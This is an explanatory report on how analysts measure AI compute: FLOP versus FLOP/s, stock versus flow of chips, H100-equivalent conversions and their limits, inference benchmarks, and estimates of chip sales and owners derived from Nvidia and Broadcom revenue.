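# Measuring how much AI compute companies and countries use

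## What AI compute is and what there is to measure

AI compute is the specialised hardware and software that people use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it sits in data centres, where thousands of AI chips work together with the memory, networking, power supply and cooling they need. *Measuring compute capacity*, an article on the AI policy site of the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), also includes the laptops and workstations of students and junior researchers, and notes that no definition of AI compute capacity is widely used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes many of the available estimates, counts the flagship chips that go into data centres but not Nvidia's gaming cards, although some AI practitioners use them.

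A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies and adds those numbers, many billions of times for a single sentence. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so AI chips are built to do thousands of them at once. Leading examples include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, which are called GPUs after the graphics chips they descend from. An AI chip like these draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, and Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

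Developers use compute for training, inference and research experiments. Training produces a model. For weeks, chips process a huge body of text, images or practice problems and adjust the model's numbers as they go. Inference is running a finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Research experiments, which the popular picture leaves out, include the work a company does before committing to a full training run. It tries out ideas at smaller scale, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that each of the three companies they examined used most of its research and development compute for this kind of work rather than for the final training runs of released models. The same chip can do all three jobs, so a count of chips doesn't show what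 a company is using them for.

### Capacity and work, stock and flow

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The two look nearly alike in print, and the common plural "FLOPs" can stand for either, but they measure different things. FLOP/s is a capacity, like the horsepower of an engine. FLOP is work done, like the distance a car has covered. A simple product connects them:

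work done (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each (FLOP/s) × utilisation × running time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a real job achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for data and for each other.

At 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits), one H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s, so a fleet of 100,000 has a peak of roughly 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. How long the fleet would take to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that some regulators use as a threshold, depends on its utilisation. For the main phase of training on the H800, a variant of the H100 made for China, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of between 15% and 35%. At 35% the 100,000 H100s would finish in 33 days, and at 15% they would need 78. An outsider who knew the exact size of the fleet could still misjudge the work done by a factor of two or more,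 and would also need to know how many of the chips worked on this model.

Stock and flow are also easily confused. The stock is all the compute in place on a given day, and the flow is what the industry adds in a quarter or a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match a fleet's peak speed). The total was about 16 million three months earlier, so the flow in the last quarter of 2025 was around 4 million.

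The stock of AI compute and the flow of new compute grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. This describes the flow, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock roughly tripled in 2025. If sales held steady from now on, the flow's growth rate would drop to zero, but the stock would keep rising for years.

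Cumulative sales are not exactly a stock either, because old chips break or are retired. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years. Sales are growing so fast that most of the chips ever sold were sold recently, so the error is probably small for now. It will grow as the large purchases of 2023 and 2024 age.

### One batch of chips, four counts

Nvidia designs its AI chips and sends the designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips and combines each with fast memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. Most chips then go to a firm such as Dell or Supermicro, which builds them into servers. Nvidia books the revenue at delivery, so chips count as sold even if they are still in the assembler's warehouse.

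The assembler passes the finished servers to a cloud company, which rents out its computers. The cloud company now owns the chips, but it has to install them, connect them to power and test them before they are operational. The deployment lag is the time from a chip's sale until it starts work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) records that CoreWeave, an American cloud company that specialises in Nvidia chips, gave its installation time as about three months in early 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of that year. Installation can also take much longer. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many installations of a new Nvidia system for months after delivery.

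Finally, an AI developer rents most of the batch, and the cloud company rents the rest to other customers. The chips available to the developer are its used compute. The following example count uses invented dates and quantities.

| Date | Sold by Nvidia | Owned by the cloud company | Operational | Used by the AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January: chips at the server assembler | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
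| 31 March: most servers delivered, first halls running | 100,000 | 90,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| 30 June: everything installed | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 |

On 31 March four analysts could publish four different figures for this batch, and all of them would be correct.

Real estimates don't match the table exactly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is based on the chip makers' revenue, so it usually counts chips as belonging to their eventual owner while some are still with the assembler. It leaves out chips that the makers haven't yet sold, and it attributes rented chips to the cloud company, not the tenant. Epoch AI also treats "used" as meaning available, so if a developer rents 80,000 chips and leaves some idle when demand is low, all 80,000 still count as used.

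Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, about 16 million were operational if chips take one quarter to deploy after sale, and about 12 million if they take two. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably had access to less than half of the operational total.

Several companies can count the same chip as part of their capacity. In June 2025 CoreWeave was due to provide capacity on its Nvidia chips to Google's cloud business, which would sell it to OpenAI for services such as ChatGPT, according to sources quoted in Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025). CoreWeave owns each chip in that arrangement, Google sells the use of it, and OpenAI uses it. Anyone who added up the capacity the three companies announced would count each chip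 three times. This mistake is easier to make because people in the industry say "buying" compute when they mean renting it, so a company that has "bought" a billion dollars' worth may not own any chips.

### Who wants the numbers

Forecasters want compute figures because compute is one of the few inputs to AI progress that outsiders can count. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI development, projects how the leading company will divide its compute, with 35% for research experiments and 20% for generating training data. It then estimates how many copies of an AI researcher the company could run, and how fast. An error in the initial compute figure would carry through to these estimates.

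Governments need to measure compute to plan for it. Many have published national AI plans without knowing how much compute their country has or how much the plan would require. Keith Strier, the Nvidia executive whom the OECD chose to lead a task force on the subject, told VentureBeat that a head of government wants to know how much AI infrastructure the country has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough. Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI and a member of the same task force, compared compute with electricity and oil, which nobody could make policy about without measuring. Some countries were already making large investments that the OECD's Karine Perset called "not necessarily well-informed". In 2023 the OECD still found that no country had enough data.

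Several governments impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, backed California's AI safety bill SB 53, it described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation. In December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. Even with a lower threshold, a FLOP in one phase of training can add far more capability than a FLOP in another. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that regulators who add them all into a single total may underestimate a model's capability.

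Investors care about compute because of what it costs. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reviewed the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale. Compute was the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion, and its commitments for future compute and infrastructure came to at least $542 billion. A developer has to pay for chips even if it has more than it needs, but having too few means turning customers away. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst wanted to know how much of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under contract, how much was under construction, and when it would have power. These stages come even earlier than "sold", and announcements of new data centres often don't distinguish between them.

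### Why the numbers are scarce

The companies that know the figures mostly keep them private. AI developers treat training compute as a trade secret because rivals could use it to work out what a given result costs. McCandlish accepted that publishing would hurt Anthropic competitively but thought the matter was important enough to do it anyway. He said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it compute and compete with it, may "gain insight" into its compute needs and use that in their own strategies. Chip makers don't publish unit sales for most chips and periods, so Epoch AI works them out from revenue and estimated prices. The OECD's task force could not compel private firms to share any information.

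Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total capacity over several years, and that it did so in units of electrical power, which analysts then have to convert into chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since offered the allocation of the company's compute as one of three regular measurements. Publicly traded companies must also disclose some of their spending. Such disclosures are useful but irregular, and each company chooses its own definitions.

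Renting makes it hard to tell how much compute each company uses, even when no one is being secretive. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a list of their assets would show few of the chips they use. The cloud companies' accounts show chips, but not who is using them. Some capacity could arguably be credited to either of two companies, as when Microsoft runs an OpenAI model on its own servers for its own customers.

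Some companies use their AI chips for several purposes. Google uses its chips to train and run the models of its laboratory, Google DeepMind, and to serve outside cloud customers, select advertisements and support its search engine. Meta uses its chips to train language models and to choose what people see on Instagram. Neither company publishes a full breakdown, and Epoch AI calls the relative size of these uses at the largest cloud owners "quite unclear". Even an exact count of Google's chips would therefore leave a wide margin of uncertainty about how much compute DeepMind uses.

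The AI compute market changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Publications* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI, a rival developer, had built for its own use. The deal made existing tables of who uses what out of date, even though no chips moved. Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes, so estimates often have to rely on bills and electricity use alone. Estimates based on an owner's or tenant's bills must also account for changes in rental prices, which rose by about 30% per chip-hour in the first months of 2026.

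Three measurement problems remain. The most basic is how much compute each company and country uses, which outsiders have to infer from chip sales, power, spending and satellite images. A harder problem is how much of AI progress comes from compute. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and if he is right, two developers with the same amount of compute may have models that differ greatly in capability. The last problem is how much compute a company or country will need, which Strier phrases as "is it enough?" Answering this requires knowing both present use and what a unit of compute can achieve, and both are changing quickly.

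## Converting different chips into one unit

AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them gives a poor idea of a fleet's capacity. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year than in the second, but the computing power it shipped doubled because the newer chips in the mix were faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the roughly 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter came to about 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e).

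### The H100e formula

Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. For a mixed fleet, it does this for each type of chip and adds up the results:

H100e = sum over all chip types of (number of chips × peak dense 8-bit speed ÷ 1,979)

Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and 1,979 is the H100's speed. 8-bit numbers are less precise than 16-bit numbers, but AI models still work with a good deal of rounding, and an H100 does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. "Dense" means that the chip carries out every operation. Manufacturers often advertise a "sparse" speed that is twice as high, which a chip can reach only by skipping numbers that are zero. Using sparse speeds in the formula by mistake doubles the estimated size of the fleet.

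The following fleet is invented, but the speeds are real.

| Chip | Number | Peak dense 8-bit speed (trillion per second) | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 40,000 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 40,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 100,000 | about 4,600 | about 2.3 | 230,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 100,000 | 1,299 | 0.66 | 66,000 |
| Total | 240,000 | | | 336,000 |

The fleet has equal numbers of Trainium2s and TPUv7s, but the TPUs supply more than two thirds of its capacity and the Trainiums a fifth.

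For chips with no 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI puts the 16-bit speed into the same formula, which can change how chips rank. Suppose chip X does 800 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and has no 8-bit arithmetic, while chip Y does 600 trillion at 16 bits and 1,200 trillion at 8 bits. X is a third faster than Y at 16-bit work, but it counts as 0.40 H100e and Y counts as 0.61. This comparison is fair for a job that can run at 8 bits, because X would have to run it at its 16-bit speed. For a job that needs 16 bits, the formula ranks the two chips in the wrong order. It also does not count 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips have and the H100 lacks.

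### What peak speed leaves out

A chip can only calculate with numbers that have arrived from its memory, and in inference, fetching them often takes much longer than the calculation. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), a simple model uses each of its numbers once, for about two operations. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it needs 15 milliseconds to read a model of 50 billion one-byte numbers. The 100 billion operations would take 0.05 milliseconds at peak speed. With a single user, the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

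Operators get around this by serving many users at once, because reading the model once can then produce a token for each of them. But the chip also has to store intermediate results from every user's conversation, known as the KV cache. The longer the conversations, the fewer of them fit, so the size of the memory matters as well as its speed. AMD's MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory and Nvidia's B200 has 180 (Hart, 2026, *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*). A large model therefore needs fewer of the AMD chips, but the H100e formula doesn't reflect this because it leaves out memory.

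Converting chips to H100e also leaves out networking. When a model is too big for one chip, operators split it across several, which must exchange results for every token. Nvidia sells its Blackwell Ultra chip in tightly linked groups of 72 (the GB300 NVL72) and in groups of eight (the B300 HGX). *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that each chip in a group of 72 can do about 1.9 times as much inference for AI agents as one in a group of eight. If one company bought 100,000 of these chips in groups of 72 and another bought 100,000 in groups of eight, both fleets would come to very roughly 250,000 H100e, but the first company could serve nearly twice as many agents.

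Fleets with the same H100e total can also do different amounts of training work. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no 8-bit arithmetic counts as half an H100e, so 200,000 of them count as 100,000 H100s. On a 16-bit training run at the same utilisation, they would do twice as much work as 100,000 H100s. If slower links between them cut their utilisation to 25% while the H100s reached 35%, they would still do about 1.4 times as much.

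Software changes how much work a chip does even after the chip is installed. Nvidia reported a 2.7-fold gain on one test in six months from software alone, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran a server with eight B300s on recorded sessions of coding agents. Nexithon Technologies reports that the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour when it could fetch the results of earlier turns from shared storage. Without that storage, 60% of the server's work on incoming text repeated work it had already done. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an interest in the result. The server's H100e figure was the same with and without the shared storage.

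Utilisation combines the effects of memory, networking and software in one number. But that number describes a particular job on a particular system, so multiplying an H100e total by a standard utilisation rate does not correct it.

### Tests of delivered speed

Hardware benchmarks measure the speed a system delivers by timing it on a fixed task. The best-known benchmark for supercomputers is Linpack, in which a machine solves a large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. The Top500, a list published twice a year, ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by their Linpack speed. In November 2026 the leader was LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflops (quintillion FLOP/s). ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) gives its theoretical peak as 2.736 exaflops, so LineShine reached 80% of its peak on Linpack.

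LineShine also leads on a companion test called HPCG, in which most of the coefficients in the equations are zero, so a machine spends far more time fetching data than calculating. It scored 0.022 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The same machine was therefore a hundred times slower on one set of equations than on another, and neither set resembles AI work. LineShine has no GPUs, according to James's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (2026), and its 64-bit speed doesn't show how fast it would be at 8 bits. The Top500 is also a weak proxy for a country's AI compute because owners choose whether to enter their machines, as the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) points out.

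MLPerf, a family of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses real AI models. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, and its inference tests measure how much output a system produces per second. Version 6.0 of the inference suite added a model that reads images, one that generates video and one that recommends content, among others. Hart (2026) notes in *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS* that version 6.1, released in September 2026, added tests with AI agents and with models that look up documents before answering. Companies choose which tests to enter, and The Decoder reports that only Nvidia submitted results for all the new tests in version 6.0.

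Even with the same model and chips, results depend on how requests arrive. In MLPerf's "offline" tests, the system has all the requests from the start and can process them in the fastest order. In the "server" tests, requests arrive one after another and the system must answer each one promptly. The cloud company Lambda found that its GB300s beat an estimate for the same number of B200s by 29% offline and 22% in server mode.

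In November 2026, AMD said that its MI455X was up to 30% faster than Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, on an offline test. The same month, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Vera Rubin led in inference for agents on MLPerf Endpoints, a new test in which MLCommons publishes results for different numbers of simultaneous requests. Both claims can be true because the tests differ. A single system's results on Endpoints also vary widely with the number of requests. With 1,536 requests at once, Vera Rubin produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got 32 tokens per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, it produced 804 tokens per second, and each user got 161.

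SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, publishes InferenceX, a set of tests it runs on over 1,000 chips. The table shows tokens per second per chip on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a very large Chinese model, as of July 2026. The results for 75 tokens per second come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, and those for 100 come from a second view of the same page.

| Speed each user gets | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 | AMD MI355X |
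|---|---|---|---|
| 75 tokens per second | 255 | 247 | 91 |
| 100 tokens per second | 117 | 193 | 57 |

At 75 tokens per second, the B200 and B300 are about level, but at 100 the B300 is 65% ahead. The MI355X counts for more in H100e than the B200 because its peak 8-bit speed is slightly higher in AMD's specifications. Yet it delivered less than half as much as the B200 in both rows. Software may explain part of that gap. SemiAnalysis used the best software it had validated for each chip, and new versions can change the results within weeks.

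Each request in that table had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Requests from coding agents typically have much more input and less output. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a test that replays sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, agreed to share. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier turns, so a system with enough memory can reuse the stored results from those turns and process only the new part.

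AA-AgentPerf, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, also replays coding sessions. In its first round, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once and an H200 only 1.4, according to Wccftech. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic as an H100 but more and faster memory, so by the H100e formula a GB300 is worth about 2.5 H200s, yet in this test it supported 41 times as many agents. Artificial Analysis developed the test with Nvidia, as Callahan points out in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*. A smaller model would also have put less strain on the H200's memory.

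These results don't carry over reliably to other workloads. Every test fixes the model, the length of the requests and the speed that users must get, and changing any of them can shift the bottleneck from arithmetic to memory or the network. These inference tests also don't measure success at the task. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* explains that such a test times the system serving the agent and doesn't grade whether the agent fixed the bug it was working on.

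### Counting a stock of chips by what it can deliver

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which rates each chip by how much inference it could do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index's unit is one GB300. Nexithon Technologies reports that by this index a GB300 has about 25 times an H100's capacity for running agents, although its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high.

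In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then combined the index with Epoch AI's data on chip sales. The method resembles the H100e calculation but uses each chip's index score in place of its peak speed. Across all chips sold to date, total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Both totals cover the same chips, so the difference has to come from the mix of chips. For every unit of peak arithmetic in place at the start of the year, the industry added another 1.6, and for every unit of inference capacity, it added another 3.6. Per unit of arithmetic, the new chips therefore had on average 2.25 times (3.6 ÷ 1.6) the inference capacity of the old ones. They had more and faster memory and better links to each other.

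The two growth rates will differ only while this ratio keeps rising. If chip makers sold only GB300s from now on, older chips would make up a shrinking share of the stock and the rates would converge. Li expects growth in inference capacity to slow.

The index comes from a model of how chips perform, so an error in that model would affect the whole series. The 4.6 figure applies only to agents, and a developer that uses most of its chips for training would have gained less from the same purchases. For questions about inference, though, the index is a better guide than peak speed. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, a comparison that can't be made in H100e alone.

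### Gigawatts, dollars and chip-hours

Most companies announce their compute as the power of a data centre, the price of a contract or the number of hours their chips ran, rather than in H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 700,000 H100e of compute, 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs. That is about 1,570 watts and $50,000 per H100e, but neither rate holds for other sites.

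To convert gigawatts into H100e, an analyst has to know which chips the site uses. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling need electricity too. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and needs about 1,400 in all, so a gigawatt can run about 714,000 of them. A GB300 is rated at 1,400 watts and needs about 2,800, but it counts as 2.5 H100e, so a gigawatt of GB300s comes to about 893,000 H100e. Epoch AI used this kind of calculation to convert OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100e. The factor of two applies to the power of the whole site, so applying it to a figure that covers only IT power (the draw of the computing equipment itself) gives too few chips.

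Power is a particularly poor guide to inference over time because chips improve so quickly. Nvidia states in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) that Vera Rubin can handle up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300. Even if the typical gain is a fraction of that, a gigawatt of new chips will do far more work than a gigawatt of old ones.

Converting chips into dollars requires a price, and prices for the same chip vary widely. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) lists hourly rental prices for a B200 from $3.50 at Vultr to $14.00 at Oracle. A budget of $1 billion rents about 32,600 B200s for a year at the lower price and about 8,200 at the higher one. Large customers negotiate their own rates, which they rarely publish. The fastest chip is also not always the cheapest to use. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) found in *AWS Challenger* that Amazon's Trainium3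 and Google's TPUs match or beat the GB300 on the cost of producing tokens.

Spending on finished AI services is even harder to convert. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured how fast the price of inference fell over 2025 and 2026. The price fell about 10% a year when each model was compared only with itself, as statistical agencies do for software, and about 52% a year after adjusting for model quality. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens per task. An analyst converting spending into a quantity of AI has to choose one of these measures, and the choice can affect the result more than any error in the spending figure.

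Chip-hours are the closest of the three to work done. To convert them into FLOP, an analyst needs the chip's speed and its utilisation. The 10²⁶ FLOP training run in the earlier example takes about 80 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation and 187 million at 15%. The conversion fails if a company doesn't name the chip, or if it counts hours it paid for while the chips were idle.

### Whether H100e is the missing unit

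The OECD's expert group on AI compute, which Strier led, reported in 2023 that it had been unable to define an "all-encompassing unit of AI compute". AI compute consists of layers of hardware and software in many configurations. The OECD also warned that common benchmarks measure performance only under very strict conditions.

H100e doesn't overturn that conclusion, because it measures only one of those layers, but it does have practical advantages. Anyone can calculate it from published specifications, it covers chips from every manufacturer, and software updates don't change it. It is probably good enough for comparing two fleets of similar chips bought in the same year. If Epoch AI's index is right, however, it could be wrong by a factor of ten when comparing a fleet of H100s with a fleet of GB300s that both run agents. The index corrects that error for one kind of work, but applying it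 to training would give misleading results.

Readers therefore need to know which chips are in an H100e total to judge how far to trust it. If a company or statistical office publishes the number of each type, others can redo the conversion for the workload they care about, which they can't do from a single total.

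## Counting the chips that exist, who owns them and where they stand

Outsiders can count AI chips in two ways. One is to work out from chip makers' revenue how many chips were sold and who bought them. The other is to measure the cooling and power equipment at data centres and work out how many chips are inside. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* and its companion database of chip owners mostly use the first method, and Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres uses the second.

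### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, so an error in estimating Nvidia's sales affects the total more than an error for any other chipmaker. Epoch starts with the quarterly revenue that Nvidia reports for its data-centre division, which came to $131.4 billion from February to October 2025. Of that, $111 billion was for "compute" (mainly chips and servers) and the rest was for networking equipment. According to Epoch's *Methodology* for chip sales, its analysts then subtract a few per cent for software and cloud services, split the remainder among chip types using what Nvidia's executives told investors, and divide each part by an estimated average price.

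In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for each chip of the version that most customers bought. At those prices, $11 billion would buy 262,000 to 333,000 chips. Each counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), so the quarter's Blackwell sales came to roughly 650,000 to 830,000 H100e.

Prices are harder to determine than revenue. Published estimates of the H100's price in 2024 ran from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because only some included a share of the server's cost. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimated from the accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would mean about 5 million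 chips, a million more than Huang's figure, so Epoch AI used higher prices and estimated a total of 4.3 million.

Epoch AI's estimate is close to Huang's 4 million partly because the team adjusted its assumptions to fit Nvidia's disclosure. According to its *Changelog*, the team found a bug in January 2026 that had made its Nvidia prices too high. Fixing the bug pushed the estimate of H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so the team raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

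Blackwell is a better test of Epoch AI's estimates. Huang's statement implied 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, and Epoch AI calculated 2.54 million, about 15% too few. Rounding can't explain the gap, and Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set Blackwell's price slightly too high, but it hasn't resolved the difference. The error is still well within Epoch AI's usual uncertainty, since most of its 90% intervals run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

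The evidence is much thinner for some other chip makers. Epoch AI takes its figures for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, from outside analysts, who disagree widely. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. The lower number may include only chips made entirely within China.

### Google's TPUs

Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, mostly for its own data centres, so they have no market price. Epoch AI estimates what Google spent on them and what each chip cost. Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was about $20 billion in its 2025 financial year. Its executives say roughly 65% of such revenue comes from custom AI chips, which gives about $13 billion. Analysts attribute around 90% of that, or roughly $12 billion, to Google.

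To estimate the price, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and smaller parts such as the power supply. It then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to produce. If Broadcom's margin is 60%, Google would pay $12,500. Epoch AI's central estimate is $12,000, in line with a report in The Information, but one semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000. The same money would buy 50% more chips at $8,000 than at $12,000.

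The mix of chips is just as uncertain. At the prices Epoch AI uses, $12 billion buys a million TPUv7s or 2.9 million of the smaller v6e. Google doesn't publish the mix, so Epoch AI infers it from product announcements and conversations with experts. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about the mix and Broadcom's margin in January 2026, its estimate of Google's spending rose by less than 3% and the number of chips by about 5%. The estimated computing power rose by 36%, because the revised mix had a larger share of newer, faster chips.

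The third-quarter TPU shipments reported in Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (November 2026) averaged 2.5 H100e per chip, up from about 2.1 the previous quarter. A TPUv7 counts as only 2.3 H100e, so unless rounding explains the difference, the shipments must have included a faster chip. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* supports this, reporting that Broadcom began production shipments of a newer TPU, the 8i, during the quarter.

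Broadcom's revenue is also becoming a less reliable guide to Google's chips. CRN reports that Broadcom has started to supply OpenAI too, so analysts have to subtract more sales to other customers. Google is bringing in a second supplier, MediaTek, and any TPUs MediaTek delivers won't appear in Broadcom's accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* cites a report that MediaTek booked capacity at TSMC to package 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut), and that this could rise to 150,000 by 2027.

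### The world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100e when the company's sales database opened in January 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* adds that these chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes. The total was based on Nvidia accounts that ran only to October 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2025 is the 20 million given earlier.

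Chip makers added about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and quarterly additions have been growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 26% a quarter. At that pace, they would have added 5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.3 million in the second, bringing the total to roughly 31 million by mid-2026.

The annual growth rate gives a similar answer. The total was about 16 million at the end of September 2025, which implies just under 13 million at the end of June if additions came at the same pace. Epoch AI found that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year from June, which puts the total at about 33 million by mid-2026. Both calculations use Epoch AI's data, so their agreement shows only that its figures are consistent. If additions kept growing at the same rate, the total would be close to 50 million by the end of 2026.

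### From sales to owners

Nvidia doesn't publish a list of what each customer spent, but it does tell investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers as a group. In several quarters up to July 2025 it attributed about 50% to "large cloud service providers", and in the quarter ending in January 2026 it attributed slightly over 50% to "hyperscalers".

These statements give similar shares for two different groups of companies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners takes the cloud providers to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The hyperscalers are those four plus Meta, which was not renting out computers to others. Adding Meta raises the earlier figure to about 60%, so the five companies' combined share had fallen. Epoch AI assumes that the statements include chips sold through server makers.

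Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide the total among the five companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, and the research firm Omdia estimated how many Hopper chips each bought in 2024. The last two columns of the table show the shares of data-centre revenue that Epoch AI derived from these estimates and other evidence.

| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's total revenue (Bloomberg) | Hopper chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share of data-centre revenue, 2025 |
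|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 125,000 | about 5% | 7% to 8% |

On average, the analysts attribute about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue to Meta. That total includes products such as gaming cards, which Meta presumably doesn't buy in quantity. The data-centre division brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Meta's share of that division's revenue was 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11%.

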